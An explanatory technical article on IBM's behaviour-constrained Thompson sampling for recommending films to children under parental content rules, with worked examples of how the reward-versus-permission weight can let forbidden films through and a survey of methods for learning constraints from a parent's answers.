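# Behaviour-constrained contextual bandits: recommending films to minors under content rules

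## Recommendation by trial and error, and why reward is not enough for a child's account

A behaviour-constrained contextual bandit is a recommendation program that learns from users' reactions which items each kind of user tends to enjoy, and separately learns from the examples of a teacher, such as a parent, which items it may offer to whom. Avinash Balakrishnan, Djallel Bouneffouf, Nicholas Mattei and Francesca Rossi of IBM Research introduced the idea in 2018 with a film recommender that lets parents restrict what their children see. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019), presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, sets out the full method. It extends the contextual bandit, an older program that learns only from users' reactions.

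### The contextual bandit

Bandit problems are named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler at a machine with several levers, or arms, each with its own unknown average payout. The gambler can learn what an arm pays only by pulling it, and trying another arm means giving up a pull on the one that has paid best so far.

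Suppose a small streaming service has three films: a cartoon, a nature documentary and a horror film. Each time someone opens the app, the service puts one of these films, called arms, at the top of the screen. To choose, it looks at the context, a list of numbers that describes the situation. Here the context is the share of the user's recent viewing that was animation and the share that was thrillers. The service then records a reward between 0 and 1, say 1 if the user watches the film to the end and 0 otherwise. It doesn't observe a reward for the other two films, so its choices determine what data it can learn from.

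A contextual bandit treats each recommendation as a separate decision and does not model how tonight's film changes what the user will want next month. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning methods that optimise engagement over a long sequence of recommendations. The bandit approach is simpler and is used commercially. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026), for example, covers a shopping site that uses a contextual bandit to rank the blocks of recommendations on a page.

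To predict rewards from contexts, Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that the expected reward of arm $k$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context $c$:

$$E[r_k \mid c] = \mu_k \cdot c$$

Each arm has its own weights $\mu_k$, which the service does not know and has to estimate. In the invented service, suppose a child arrives whose recent viewing was half animation and half thrillers, so that $c = (0.5, 0.5)$, and suppose the true weights are as follows.

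| Film | True weights (animation, thrillers) | Expected reward for this child |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.55 |
| Documentary | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.40 |
| Horror film | (0.4, 1.0) | 0.70 |

The horror film is the one this child is likeliest to finish. (In their own film experiment the IBM researchers swap the roles: the context is a film's genres, and the arms are the users to whom the system might recommend it. The mathematics is the same.)

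The usual yardstick for a bandit is regret, the reward it loses compared with some ideal policy. Over $T$ rounds,

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\, r_{k^*(t)}(t) - r_{k(t)}(t) \,\right]$$

where $k(t)$ is the arm the bandit chose in round $t$ and $k^*(t)$ is the arm with the highest reward for that round's context. Offering this child the cartoon costs 0.15 of expected regret, and offering the documentary costs 0.30. The ideal policy in this definition picks the most rewarding film every time and takes no account of any rule. A live service cannot compute its own regret, because it never sees the rewards of the films it did not offer. Researchers compute it on data sets in which they know, or have filled in, every reward.

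### One round of Thompson sampling

The obvious strategy is greedy: estimate each film's reward from past data and offer the film with the highest estimate. But a greedy learner can get stuck on a poor option. Russo and colleagues simulated one on three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the learner tries the worst option first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that option rises above the starting estimate of 50% for the other two. It keeps choosing the worst option, and because the estimate settles near 70%, still above 50%, it never tries the others. To find the better options, the learner needs exploration, which means making choices partly for the information they bring, as well as exploitation, which means choosing what already looks best.

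Thompson sampling balances trying uncertain options against picking the one that has done best so far. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for allocating patients in clinical trials, and researchers mostly ignored it until about 2010. In 2017, Russo and colleagues listed Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix among its users. The learner keeps a range of plausible values for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. Russo and colleagues give an example with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A greedy learner would always pick the first. Thompson sampling picks the first with probability 0.82 and the third with probability 0.18, because the third has had only five tries and might still turn out to be the best. It almost never picks the second,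 which a thousand tries have all but ruled out.

Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, extended the procedure to contexts, and the IBM method builds on their version. A round at the film service goes like this:

1. For every film $k$ the service holds a mean $\hat\mu_k$, its current best guess at the film's weights, and a matrix $B_k$, which records how much evidence it has and from what kinds of user. At the start the mean is all zeros and $B_k$ is the identity matrix $I$.
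2. A user arrives with context $c$.
3. For every film the service draws one plausible set of weights, $\tilde\mu_k \sim N(\hat\mu_k,\, v^2 B_k^{-1})$. This is a bell curve centred on the mean, and it narrows as evidence builds up in $B_k$. The constant $v$ sets how widely the draws scatter.
4. The service offers the film with the highest value of $\tilde\mu_k \cdot c$.
5. It observes the reward $r$ and updates that film only. It adds $cc^\top$ to $B_k$, adds $rc$ to a running total $f_k$ that began at zero, and sets $\hat\mu_k = B_k^{-1} f_k$.

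For example, suppose the first child, with $c = (0.5, 0.5)$, gets the cartoon and finishes it. The cartoon's mean weights move from (0, 0) to (0.33, 0.33), so its predicted reward for an identical child rises from 0 to 0.33, and the variance of that prediction shrinks by a third. The estimate rises slowly because the identity matrix pulls it toward zero; ten finished viewings in a row would bring it to 0.83. The update also affects predictions for children the service has never met. For a child who watches only animation, the predicted reward is now also 0.33, though its variance has shrunk by only a sixth.

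### What goes wrong on a child's account

Now suppose the child's parent has ruled out horror. The procedure above has no way to take this rule into account. This child finishes the horror film 70% of the time and the cartoon 55% of the time, so a bandit that works properly will end up offering the horror film nearly always. Agrawal and Goyal proved that the total regret of their algorithm grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This is normally desirable, but here it means that the average shortfall from the horror film's reward shrinks towards zero. A recommender that obeyed the parent would add 0.15 of regret in every round, so by this measure it would look faulty.

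Exploration makes the problem worse in the early rounds. At the start, all three films have the same mean and spread, so each has a one-in-three chance of being ranked first. Even a horror film that the child would hate is offered regularly until the bad reactions accumulate. Switching exploration off does not solve the problem either, because a greedy learner that happens to start with the horror film and gets a good reaction may never switch to another.

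The service could include the parent's view in the reward, scoring every forbidden film as zero, if someone supplied a verdict after each recommendation. Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that nobody will, because a parent who sets up an account is not there for every film that follows. They therefore keep the rule separate from the reward. They define a behavioural constraint as a rule about which options are permissible for which users, whatever reward those options would bring. This separation also lets the service distinguish a film that bored the child from one that the parent forbade, which it could not do with a single blended score.

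The system therefore has two aims, high reward (equivalently, low regret $R(T)$) and few violations. The violation count, which the IBM papers call behavioural error and write $E(T)$, is the number of rounds in which the system chose a forbidden option. Over 1,000 visits by the child in the example, always offering the horror film gives an expected regret of 0 and 1,000 violations, while always offering the cartoon gives an expected regret of 150 and no violations. No policy achieves zero on both. The aims would not conflict for a child whose favourite is the cartoon, so how much regret a rule adds depends on how often the forbidden films are also the favourites. The IBM algorithm, Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling (BCTS), has a reward weight, σ, that sets how far it follows reward and how far it follows the learned rule.

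Real services do recommend unsuitable content to minors, although the best recent figures concern short videos, not films. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) reports a six-month study in which researchers ran simulated teenage accounts on the short-video platforms Douyin and Kwai and collected what the feeds served. An automated classifier marked 6.11% of 186,727 videos as potentially harmful to teenagers. More than half of those were classed as child sexual exploitation imagery, which is a matter for the platform and the police rather than for parental settings. The study treats the feeds as black boxes, so its results don't show how much of the problem comes from optimising for reward and how much from poor moderation. Those feeds may not be bandits, since *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) reports that neural networks without exploration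 are the more common recommenders today. Such a network has the same limitation if it learns only from what users watch.

### The IBM project

The four researchers first showed their system in public on 17 July 2018, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Stockholm. The accompanying three-page paper, *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018), presents an interactive film recommender. Ben Dickson described its two stages in VentureBeat shortly before the conference. First, a parent gives examples of suitable and unsuitable films. Then the child uses the system, which adapts to the child's reactions. A slider lets the parent choose the balance between the content rules and the child's preferences.

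The interface could also highlight which features of a film lay behind a recommendation. IBM's patent application *Constrained Decision-making And Explanation Of A Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2020), first filed five days before the demonstration, describes how. The system takes a context that marks each feature as present or absent, multiplies each mark by the weight it has learned for that feature, and lists the features with the largest results. It can do this with the reward weights or with the weights it learned from the parent, so in principle a parent could see whether "comedy" contributed to a recommendation because the child likes comedies or because the parent's examples allowed them.

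Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) posted the preprint of their AAAI paper that September and gave their affiliation as the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab; Dickson names the MIT Media Lab as a partner in the work. The AAAI paper came out in early 2019, with experiments on film ratings and on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and an article in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* followed the same year. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2019), presented at the same AAAI meeting, placed the bandit within a wider programme, alongside a second IBM approach that writes preferences and ethical priorities as explicit logical statements and measures the distance between them. By then, an overlapping team had begun to extend the idea beyond single recommendations. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf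 and colleagues, 2018) applied it to tasks with many steps, using a bandit to switch between a policy for earning reward and one for following the constraints.

Dickson noted in VentureBeat that the method suits a child's account better than an adult's own because the parent sets the rule and the child's clicks supply the reward. An adult who wants to spend less time on the phone has to do both, and Mattei said of such self-imposed rules that "if you can express them, you can also override them".

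Mattei also explained why the system learns from examples when a parent could just tick boxes. He granted that an explicit set of rules is easy to define, but said that with vast amounts of online material "you can't always write down exactly all the rules". The argument is weaker where material is already labelled. Films come with genres and age ratings, and a parent can write "no horror for anyone under 13" in a few seconds. In IBM's patent application, the system can apply an explicit rule like this as a mask, which removes forbidden options before the bandit chooses. Examples are more useful where labels are missing or too coarse, as when a parent minds cruelty but not slapstick and the catalogue files both under "action". According to Dickson, the IBM researchers chose films because plenty of film data already existed and because the gap between what users like and what is proper for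 them is easy to see in films.

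## Learning what is permitted from a parent's examples

BCTS works in two phases, and the parent takes part only in the first. In this teaching phase, before recommending anything, the system presents the parent with a fixed number, $N$, of sample choices and learns a permission score from the answers.

### The teaching phase

With the three films of the invented service, one round of teaching goes like this:

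1. A context $c$ appears, such as the earlier child's $(0.5, 0.5)$.
2. The learner picks one film $k$, either by Thompson sampling or at random.
3. The parent says whether this child may watch that film. The answer $r^e$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
4. The learner updates its permission model for that film only. This model has the same form as the reward model. Multiplying its mean by $c$ gives the film's permission score for this child.

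The permission models stop updating after $N$ rounds. In the second phase, the child's reactions still update the reward estimates, but the parent no longer answers questions about what is permitted, so the system cannot correct a mistake from the first phase. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest as future work a version that could ask the teacher more questions during the second phase.

If the parent approves the cartoon for this child, its permission score rises from 0 to 0.33, just as its reward estimate did after one finished viewing. If the parent refuses the horror film, its score stays at 0, because a refusal is coded as 0 and adds nothing to the running total. Only the spread around the score shrinks. A film the parent has never judged also has a score of 0, so the learner can tell a refused film from an unjudged one only by this spread. Coding a refusal as −1 would separate their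 scores, but BCTS uses 0 and 1.

The AAAI paper is inconsistent about what the teacher's signal means. It calls $r^e$ a reward, and the algorithm favours options that score high on it. In the formal problem statement, however, $r^e$ marks a violation that the system should minimise, and the violation count $E(T)$ simply adds up its values. Both cannot hold: if 1 meant "forbidden", the same algorithm would seek out forbidden films. The film experiment settles the matter, since there a 0 marks a film that the system may not recommend. So 1 means allowed, a higher permission score means more acceptable, and the violation count is

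$$E(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\, 1 - r^e_{k(t)}(t) \,\right]$$

The choice of arms also matters, because each arm has its own permission model. If the arms are films, an answer about one film doesn't affect the predictions for any other, and a newly added film starts with no examples. If the arms are users and the films are the contexts, as in IBM's film experiment, each user has one permission model that covers every film. A "no" to one horror film then gives other horror films a lower score for that child than a "yes" would have. This second arrangement suits a parent, who has one child in mind and a large catalogue to cover.

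In the published algorithm, the learner picks each example and the parent only judges it, although Rossi and Mattei describe the parent as supplying the examples. How the learner picks examples makes a large difference.

### Why seeking approval teaches the learner little

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained one learner on examples chosen by Thompson sampling and another on examples chosen at random. The comparison is cleanest when the reward weight σ is 0, because the system then follows only the permission score. The table gives the number of violations in 50,000 recommendations, averaged over five runs.

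| Answers from the teacher | Thompson sampling chose the examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 787.4 | 177.2 |
| 10,000 | 296.0 | 32.2 |
| 50,000 | 322.2 | 1.0 |
| 75,000 | 224.2 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 489.0 | 0.0 |

Random examples outperform Thompson sampling at every size, by a factor of more than 300 at 50,000 answers. They also improve steadily with more answers, while Thompson sampling does worse with 100,000 than with 10,000.

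Balakrishnan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. A likely explanation, which they did not test, is that Thompson sampling treats the parent's "yes" as a reward and tries to maximize the number it receives. Once it has found some options that the parent approves, it keeps submitting those for approval and rarely returns to the forbidden ones, so its estimates for the forbidden options remain uncertain.

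A small calculation shows how this could produce violations later. Suppose the learner can ask 20 questions about the cartoon and the horror film, for the same child as before, with the constant $v$ that scales the random draws set at 0.5. An approval-seeking learner might ask 18 questions about the cartoon and 2 about the horror film, and end with permission scores of 0.90 and 0. A learner that splits the questions evenly ends with 0.83 and 0. In every round, BCTS draws a plausible value around each score and compares the draws. The approval-seeker's draws for the horror film vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.25 against 0.14 for the even splitter. The horror film's draw beats the cartoon's about 5 times in 10,000 for the approval-seeker and about 0.2 times in 10,000 for the even splitter. Over 50,000 visits, that makes about 25 violations against 1. These violations do not narrow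 the spread of the draws, as a bad result would in ordinary Thompson sampling, because the parent has left.

Thompson sampling is designed for settings where every bad choice causes some loss. In the teaching phase, a refusal takes only a moment of the parent's time, because no child sees the film. The learner does not need to avoid refusals, and each one provides information about where the rule applies.

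### Asking only about films that could still be chosen

Random questions are better than approval-seeking ones, but many of them are wasted on films whose status is already clear. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) worked out how to choose questions so that a learner finds the most rewarding allowed option, with high confidence, after asking as few as possible. They call this problem constrained best-arm identification. Each option is a list of $d$ features. The learner knows every option's reward but not which options are allowed. It can ask about any option and gets a noisy reading of its permission score, which is again a weighted sum of the features. One of their examples is a manufacturer that wants the lowest-calorie cookie that 95% of customers like. Calories are easy to compute from the recipe, but each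 taste test costs money.

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), keeps an interval of plausible permission scores for every option. In their version, high values are forbidden. The signs are reversed here, so an option is allowed when its score is 0 or more. Suppose one child's intervals are as follows.

| Film | Known reward | Plausible permission scores | What ACOL does |
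|---|---|---|---|
| Horror film | 0.70 | −0.9 to −0.3 | Drops it: certainly forbidden |
| Thriller | 0.65 | −0.2 to 0.3 | Asks |
| Fantasy adventure | 0.60 | −0.1 to 0.5 | Asks |
| Cartoon | 0.55 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Keeps it as the best film known to be allowed |
| Documentary | 0.40 | −0.3 to 0.4 | Drops it: cannot beat the cartoon |

Whether the documentary is allowed can't change which film ACOL returns, so ACOL doesn't ask about it. It concentrates on reducing the uncertainty about the thriller and the fantasy adventure. If the thriller turns out to be allowed, ACOL can also rule out the fantasy adventure, which brings less reward, so it stops and returns the thriller. If both turn out to be forbidden, it returns the cartoon.

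How many questions this takes depends on how close the options lie to the boundary between allowed and forbidden. Lindner and colleagues define a measure of difficulty, $H$, and prove that

$$H \le \frac{d}{C^2}$$

where $C$ is the distance of the closest option from the boundary. Some problems reach this limit, for instance when no film's score can be worked out from the others and all lie equally close to the boundary. With ten genres and a closest distance of 0.5, the worst case is 10/0.25 = 40. If the closest film lies only 0.1 from the boundary, it is 10/0.01 = 1,000. So a film five times closer makes the problem 25 times harder.

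The number of questions depends on $H$, how noisy the answers are, and how sure the learner must be. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the learner must be right 95% of the time, the lower bound is about 4.2 times $H$, which is 170 questions in the first case and 4,200 in the second. The guarantee for ACOL is much looser. For a catalogue of ten such films, its formula gives roughly 2,700 questions in the first case and 350,000 in the second.

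These figures are for a teacher whose answers vary at random. When Lindner and colleagues use yes-or-no answers, they treat the score as setting the probability of a "yes". A film 0.5 inside the boundary gets a "yes" 75% of the time, and one 0.1 inside gets it 55% of the time, so the learner has to ask about a borderline film many times to find out which answer is more common. The theory counts each repeated answer as new evidence, but a real parent would remember the last answer and repeat it, or lose patience, so some of those thousands of questions could never be asked in practice.

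In synthetic tests, every method found the right option, but some needed more questions than others. One family of problems had two options on either side of the boundary and a growing number of options irrelevant to where the boundary lay. As the number of irrelevant options grew, random questioning needed more questions, as did a method that reduced uncertainty evenly over all options. ACOL's count did not rise, and it stayed close to that of an idealised learner that already knew the rule and used it to plan its questions.

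Lindner and colleagues also tested learners that try to maximise reward while they query. One learner queried only options already known to be allowed. It was especially slow on a problem with ten evenly spaced options and a cut-off at 0.25, and it stopped making progress in all their other test problems. This supports the explanation of the IBM result, though the match isn't exact, because this learner was maximising a known reward while Thompson sampling was maximising approval. A second learner queried whichever uncertain option had the highest reward. It was also slower than the greedy version of ACOL on the ten-option problem, but it was faster on some randomly generated problems with hand-tuned intervals. The poor performance seems to come mainly from avoiding uncertain options, and less from considering reward.

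ACOL would not fit directly into BCTS. It needs to know the rewards in advance, but when a parent sets up an account, the service does not yet know what the child likes. It also stops once it has found one film, while a child's account needs many, and the child's tastes will change. If the child later takes to documentaries, a question that ACOL skipped becomes relevant, and the parent may no longer be there to answer it. ACOL can also try forbidden options while it learns, but this is harmless in a teaching phase where only the parent sees the title. BCTS can still use ACOL's method of asking about the films whose permissibility is most uncertain. This method does not depend on the rewards, and Lindner and colleagues show that even without the reward filter, the number of questions is at most of order $d/C^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

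Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, drop the assumption of known rewards. Their learner can test an option's reward or its permissibility separately, and rules out each option by whichever test is easier. The number of tests grows with one over the squared gap. If a film's reward is 0.3 below that of the best allowed film and its permission value is 0.05 from the threshold, the difficulty of ruling it out is about 11 on reward and 400 on permission, so the learner should test the reward. Their motivating case is drug discovery, where a laboratory can measure the potency of a toxic compound without giving it to anyone. On a child's account, however, the only way to test the reward of a doubtful film is to show it to the child, which the rule is meant to prevent.

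Both methods keep asking questions until the answer reaches a chosen level of confidence. A parent is more likely to answer a fixed number of questions and then stop. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) gives an algorithm for this case whose probability of error shrinks at the fastest possible exponential rate as the number of questions grows.

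### How many answers a parent can give

The IBM learners had between 5,000 and 100,000 answers, covering 100 users. At five seconds an answer, giving them all would take 7 to 139 hours, but a parent answering for one child would have far less to do. With random examples, each user received about a hundredth of the answers, so the smallest training set held roughly 50 per user, or four minutes' work. At that size the system broke the rule in 177 of 50,000 rounds, about 0.35%. With 100 answers per user the rate fell to 0.06%.

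These rates probably overstate how well the system learns what is permitted. At σ = 0 it always picks the option with the highest draw for permission, so it can do well without knowing which of the others are permitted. The teacher was a program that applied a fixed rule consistently. The rule was also simple, with one yes-or-no entry per genre for each age group, and a parent could have filled in those ten entries faster than answering 50 questions.

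Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people without programming experience, mostly undergraduates, to build a personal filter for YouTube comments in three ways, with 15 minutes for each: labelling examples, writing keyword rules, and describing the unwanted comments to a language model. The labelling system had users judge the comments it was least certain about, but the language model still produced the best filters. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much unwanted material a filter catches with how often its removals are right, was 0.14 higher than that of labelling and 0.11 higher than that of rules. The model was a GPT-4 version from 2023, so the gap may well be larger today.

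Participants found labelling the least demanding of the three, and preferred it when they sensed what they disliked but could not put it into words. A parent who minds cruelty but not slapstick could be in the same position. Participants who knew what they wanted found labelling tiresome, and one objected to making "50 small decisions" to express a preference they could have stated in a sentence. Parents may take longer to judge films than comments, since they can read a comment in seconds but may not have seen the film.

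A system can learn from far fewer answers if the parent gives a reason with each refusal. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) tested a learner called TRACE on several tasks, including film recommendation to a simulated user with hidden requirements. When a recommendation fails, the user might say that they wanted something from the 1990s. TRACE treats this as a guess about the requirement, tries further recommendations that satisfy the guess, and adopts it only if the replies don't contradict it. In the film task, TRACE met all the requirements 73% of the time when it could show at most 20 recommendation lists. A quicker version that tested each guess once reached 65% after an average of 4.4 rounds of feedback.

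At its default settings, TRACE succeeded 90% of the time when the feedback named the broken requirement, but 51% of the time when it only revealed whether the reply contradicted the current guess. Li and colleagues' theory explains the gap. Without reasons, the learner has to work through all possible rules, so the number of tests grows with the length of that list. With reasons, it grows with the number of rules the user actually has, divided by the chance that a reply reveals one of them. If there are 100 possible rules, three real ones and an even chance of a useful reply, that means 100 tests without reasons and 6 with them, before constants and logarithmic factors. Testing a guess before adopting it also protects against misunderstanding. When the researchers corrupted half of the stated reasons, TRACE still succeeded 60% of the time, while the best method that adopted reasons immediately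 succeeded 8% of the time. However, the users were simulated, and their requirements described what they wanted to watch, which is easier to state than everything a parent would object to.

Parents can also compare films, and may find it easier to say which of two is milder than to judge either one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns a safety rule from such comparisons, but it also collects a safe-or-unsafe label for each example. It needs the labels because comparisons only rank the options. In the usual model of preferences, adding the same amount to every option's score leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so they can't determine where the line between allowed and forbidden falls.

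The learner could also infer the rules by watching behaviour, without asking questions. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that infers rules from the routes of a simulated walker on a grid of 81 squares. The learner knows the penalty for each step and the reward for reaching the goal, so it can work out the route a walker without rules would take. Detours from that route reveal the rules. If a walker takes two extra steps, at a penalty of 4 each, to avoid a blue square, the penalty for entering that square must be at least 8. The inferred rules are soft constraints, which penalise violations but do not forbid them outright. In tests with up to 100 demonstrations, and at the most favourable detection threshold, the method almost never inferred a rule that wasn't there, even from small sets. Rules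 learned on one grid also helped on new ones, which is encouraging for a film catalogue that keeps changing.

Glazier and colleagues did not score the rules their method missed, because demonstrations hold no information about a forbidden square if no sensible route passes near it. A household's viewing history has the same gap. If a child loves horror but never watches any, there is probably a rule against it. But if the child has no interest in war films, their absence from the history doesn't show whether the parent would allow them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) tries to fill such gaps by choosing which demonstration to request next. Its method samples several versions of the unknown rule that are plausible given what it has learned so far, and uses them to find situations where a demonstration would be informative. It needs no examples of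 forbidden behaviour, but somebody still has to provide each new demonstration.

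## How reward and permission are combined into one choice

In its second phase, BCTS balances the child's reactions against what the parent taught it by adding two estimates together.

### The scoring rule

With films as the arms, a round of the second phase goes like this:

1. A child arrives with context $c$.
2. For every film $k$, the system draws one plausible set of reward weights, $\tilde\mu_k$, as in ordinary Thompson sampling.
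3. For every film it also draws one plausible set of permission weights, $\tilde\mu^e_k$, from the beliefs it held when the teaching phase ended.
4. It multiplies both sets by the context and adds the results, using the reward weight σ:

$$\text{score}_k = \sigma\,(\tilde\mu_k \cdot c) + (1-\sigma)\,(\tilde\mu^e_k \cdot c)$$

5. It offers the film with the highest score.
6. It observes the child's reaction and updates that film's reward model. The permission models stay as they were.

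At σ = 1 the permission term vanishes, so BCTS becomes ordinary Thompson sampling and the parent's answers have no effect. At σ = 0 the system still records the child's reactions but doesn't use them to choose films, so it chooses poorly among permitted ones. If the cartoon has a permission score of 0.90 and the documentary 0.85, the system will favour the cartoon even for a child who dislikes cartoons. A small positive σ lets the child's taste decide between films that the parent finds about equally acceptable.

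Because σ enters only at step 4, a parent can change it at any time and the next recommendation will reflect the change. A service that combined the parent's view and the child's reactions into a single reward would have to relearn from scratch after such a change.

### Where the choice flips

Suppose for now that both models have settled and that the random draws can be ignored. A horror film that the parent forbids has a reward estimate of 0.9 for this child and a permission score of 0.1. A family film has a reward estimate of 0.3 and a permission score of 0.9.

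| Film | Reward | Permission | Score at σ = 0.5 | Score at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror film | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Family film | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

At σ = 0.5 the system offers the family film. At σ = 0.75 it offers the forbidden one. The choice flips where the two scores are equal:

$$0.9\sigma + 0.1(1-\sigma) = 0.3\sigma + 0.9(1-\sigma)$$

Collecting terms gives $0.6\sigma = 0.8(1-\sigma)$. In general, the switching point is

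$$\sigma^* = \frac{\text{permission gap}}{\text{permission gap} + \text{reward gap}}$$

which here is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. Above this value the horror film wins.

The switching point falls as the reward gap grows, so violations occur where the child most wants the forbidden film. A child who only slightly prefers the horror film, with a reward gap of 0.1, has a switching point of 0.89 and would still get the family film at σ = 0.75. The same slider position therefore enforces the rule less strictly for a child who strongly prefers horror, so a parent who forbids horror because the child keeps asking for it gets the least protection.

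The formula selects the forbidden film when its reward advantage exceeds the permission gap multiplied by (1 − σ)/σ. In the example, this threshold is 0.27 at σ = 0.75, 0.8 at σ = 0.5 and 2.4 at σ = 0.25. Since rewards run from 0 to 1, no film can have an advantage of 2.4, so at σ = 0.25 the rule holds however much the child likes horror.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, prove a related result for an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The agent gives each a fixed weight and chooses with some randomness. If the task has any positive weight, the probability of breaking the rule approaches 1 as the task becomes more valuable, even in situations where people never approve of breaking it. Their model puts no upper limit on the task's value. BCTS caps its rewards, which makes a low σ safe in the example.

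Brennan and colleagues trace the problem to using the same weights in every situation. Some situations call for a trade-off and others for a firm rule, and one pair of weights can't provide both. For example, a parent may refuse sexual violence absolutely and only mildly prefer documentaries to cartoons, yet a single σ governs both. Graded answers would help a little by giving the absolute rule a wider permission gap. Rossi told VentureBeat that the IBM team had also experimented with examples that expressed priorities. But a wider gap only increases the reward needed to outweigh a rule, whereas a mask excludes forbidden films regardless of their reward.

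### What σ means depends on the scales

The switching point of 0.57 depends on measuring reward as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the service measures minutes watched instead, and the child watches 90 minutes of the horror film and 30 of the family film. The reward gap is now 60, the permission gap is still 0.8, and the switching point falls to 0.013. With the slider at 0.05, the service would recommend the horror film, even though that setting looks very cautious.

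Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, address the same problem for agents that must balance several ethical theories. If one theory scores actions in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", a weighted sum gives the second far too much influence. Their proposed methods for theories with no common unit include variance voting, which divides each theory's scores by how much they typically vary across the available actions.

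If this kind of rescaling were applied separately to each choice between two films, it would make the reward and permission gaps the same size, so the slider's switching point would be exactly 0.5 for every child. But a permission gap of 0.01 between two acceptable films would then count as much as the gap of 0.8 between a forbidden film and an allowed one. Ecoffet and Lehman average the variation over many situations, so a large gap still counts for more than a small one, but a strong enough liking for a film can again outweigh the rule.

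Even when both scores run from 0 to 1, the formula uses the permission gap the system has learned, which may be narrower than the true gap. In the earlier example, one approval of the cartoon raised its permission score to 0.33, while the refused horror film stayed at 0. With a reward gap of 0.6, the switching point is then 0.36. After ten approvals, the cartoon's score is 0.83 and the switching point is 0.58. If a parent sets the slider to 0.5, the system would therefore break the rule after one approval but follow it after ten, even though the rule and the child are the same.

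More answers do not always close the difference, because the permission score is a weighted sum of features, which cannot represent some rules. Suppose the service keeps one permission model for the child, based on genres, and the parent allows ordinary comedies but refuses horror films and horror comedies. With many answers, equally divided among the three kinds, the best-fitting weights are 2/3 for comedy and −1/3 for horror. An ordinary comedy then scores 0.67 and a horror comedy 0.33, so the learned gap is a third, while the true gap is 1. If the child prefers the horror comedy by 0.6, the switching point is again 0.36.

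Scales also change over time on a live service. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on YouTube in which Google engineers altered the ranking model in a way they knew would lower a secondary measure, an unnamed property of the videos. The measure fell by 13.4% with its old weight, but by only 2.25% with a re-tuned one. The measure was not specific to children, but a parent's slider would have the same problem, because its effect would change with every large update to the recommender even though its position stayed the same.

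### Unlucky draws and uncorrected mistakes

The random draws matter most when the scores are close. At σ = 0.5, the family film leads the horror film by only 0.10. If every reward and permission estimate in the example has a standard deviation of 0.05, the horror film gets the higher draw about 2% of the time. Raising the standard deviation of the permission estimates to 0.25 increases that to about 29%. More viewing data would barely lower this figure, because it improves only the reward estimates. Even with perfect knowledge of the child's tastes, it would still be about 29%.

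The balance also shifts as the system learns. Suppose the permissions are known exactly, σ is 0.75, and the constant $v$ that scales the draws is 0.5, as before. On the first visit of the child with $c = (0.5, 0.5)$, both reward estimates are 0 and the family film leads by 0.20 on permission alone. The draws still put the horror film ahead about 30% of the time. The system learns from some of those offers how much the child likes horror, and as the reward estimates approach 0.9 for the horror film and 0.3 for the family film, it chooses the horror film nearly every time. A parent who tries out the slider on the first evening will therefore see horror recommended less often than the child will a month later.

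A mistake in the permission model is worse than an unlucky draw because it recurs on every visit. Suppose the parent misjudges the horror film from its poster and approves it, so that its permission score is 0.9 instead of 0.1. The two films now have the same permission score, and the horror film wins at every σ above 0. Moving the slider towards the rules does not help, because the permission score itself is wrong. The child's reactions can't correct the mistake either, because finishing the film raises its reward estimate and makes the next offer more likely.

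A correct rule can also go out of date. Rossi and Mattei ask how a system's ethical boundary can adapt as a community's principles change. A family's rules can change faster than a community's. If the context doesn't include the child's age, a permission model that a parent taught for a nine-year-old will still apply when the child is fourteen, unless someone repeats the teaching phase.

### Switching between two policies

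Policy orchestration, the many-step method of Noothigattu and colleagues, keeps reward and rules separate for longer than BCTS does. The arms of its contextual bandit are two complete policies, one reward-driven and one rule-following, whereas the arms in BCTS are single options. At each step, the bandit picks which policy makes the next move.

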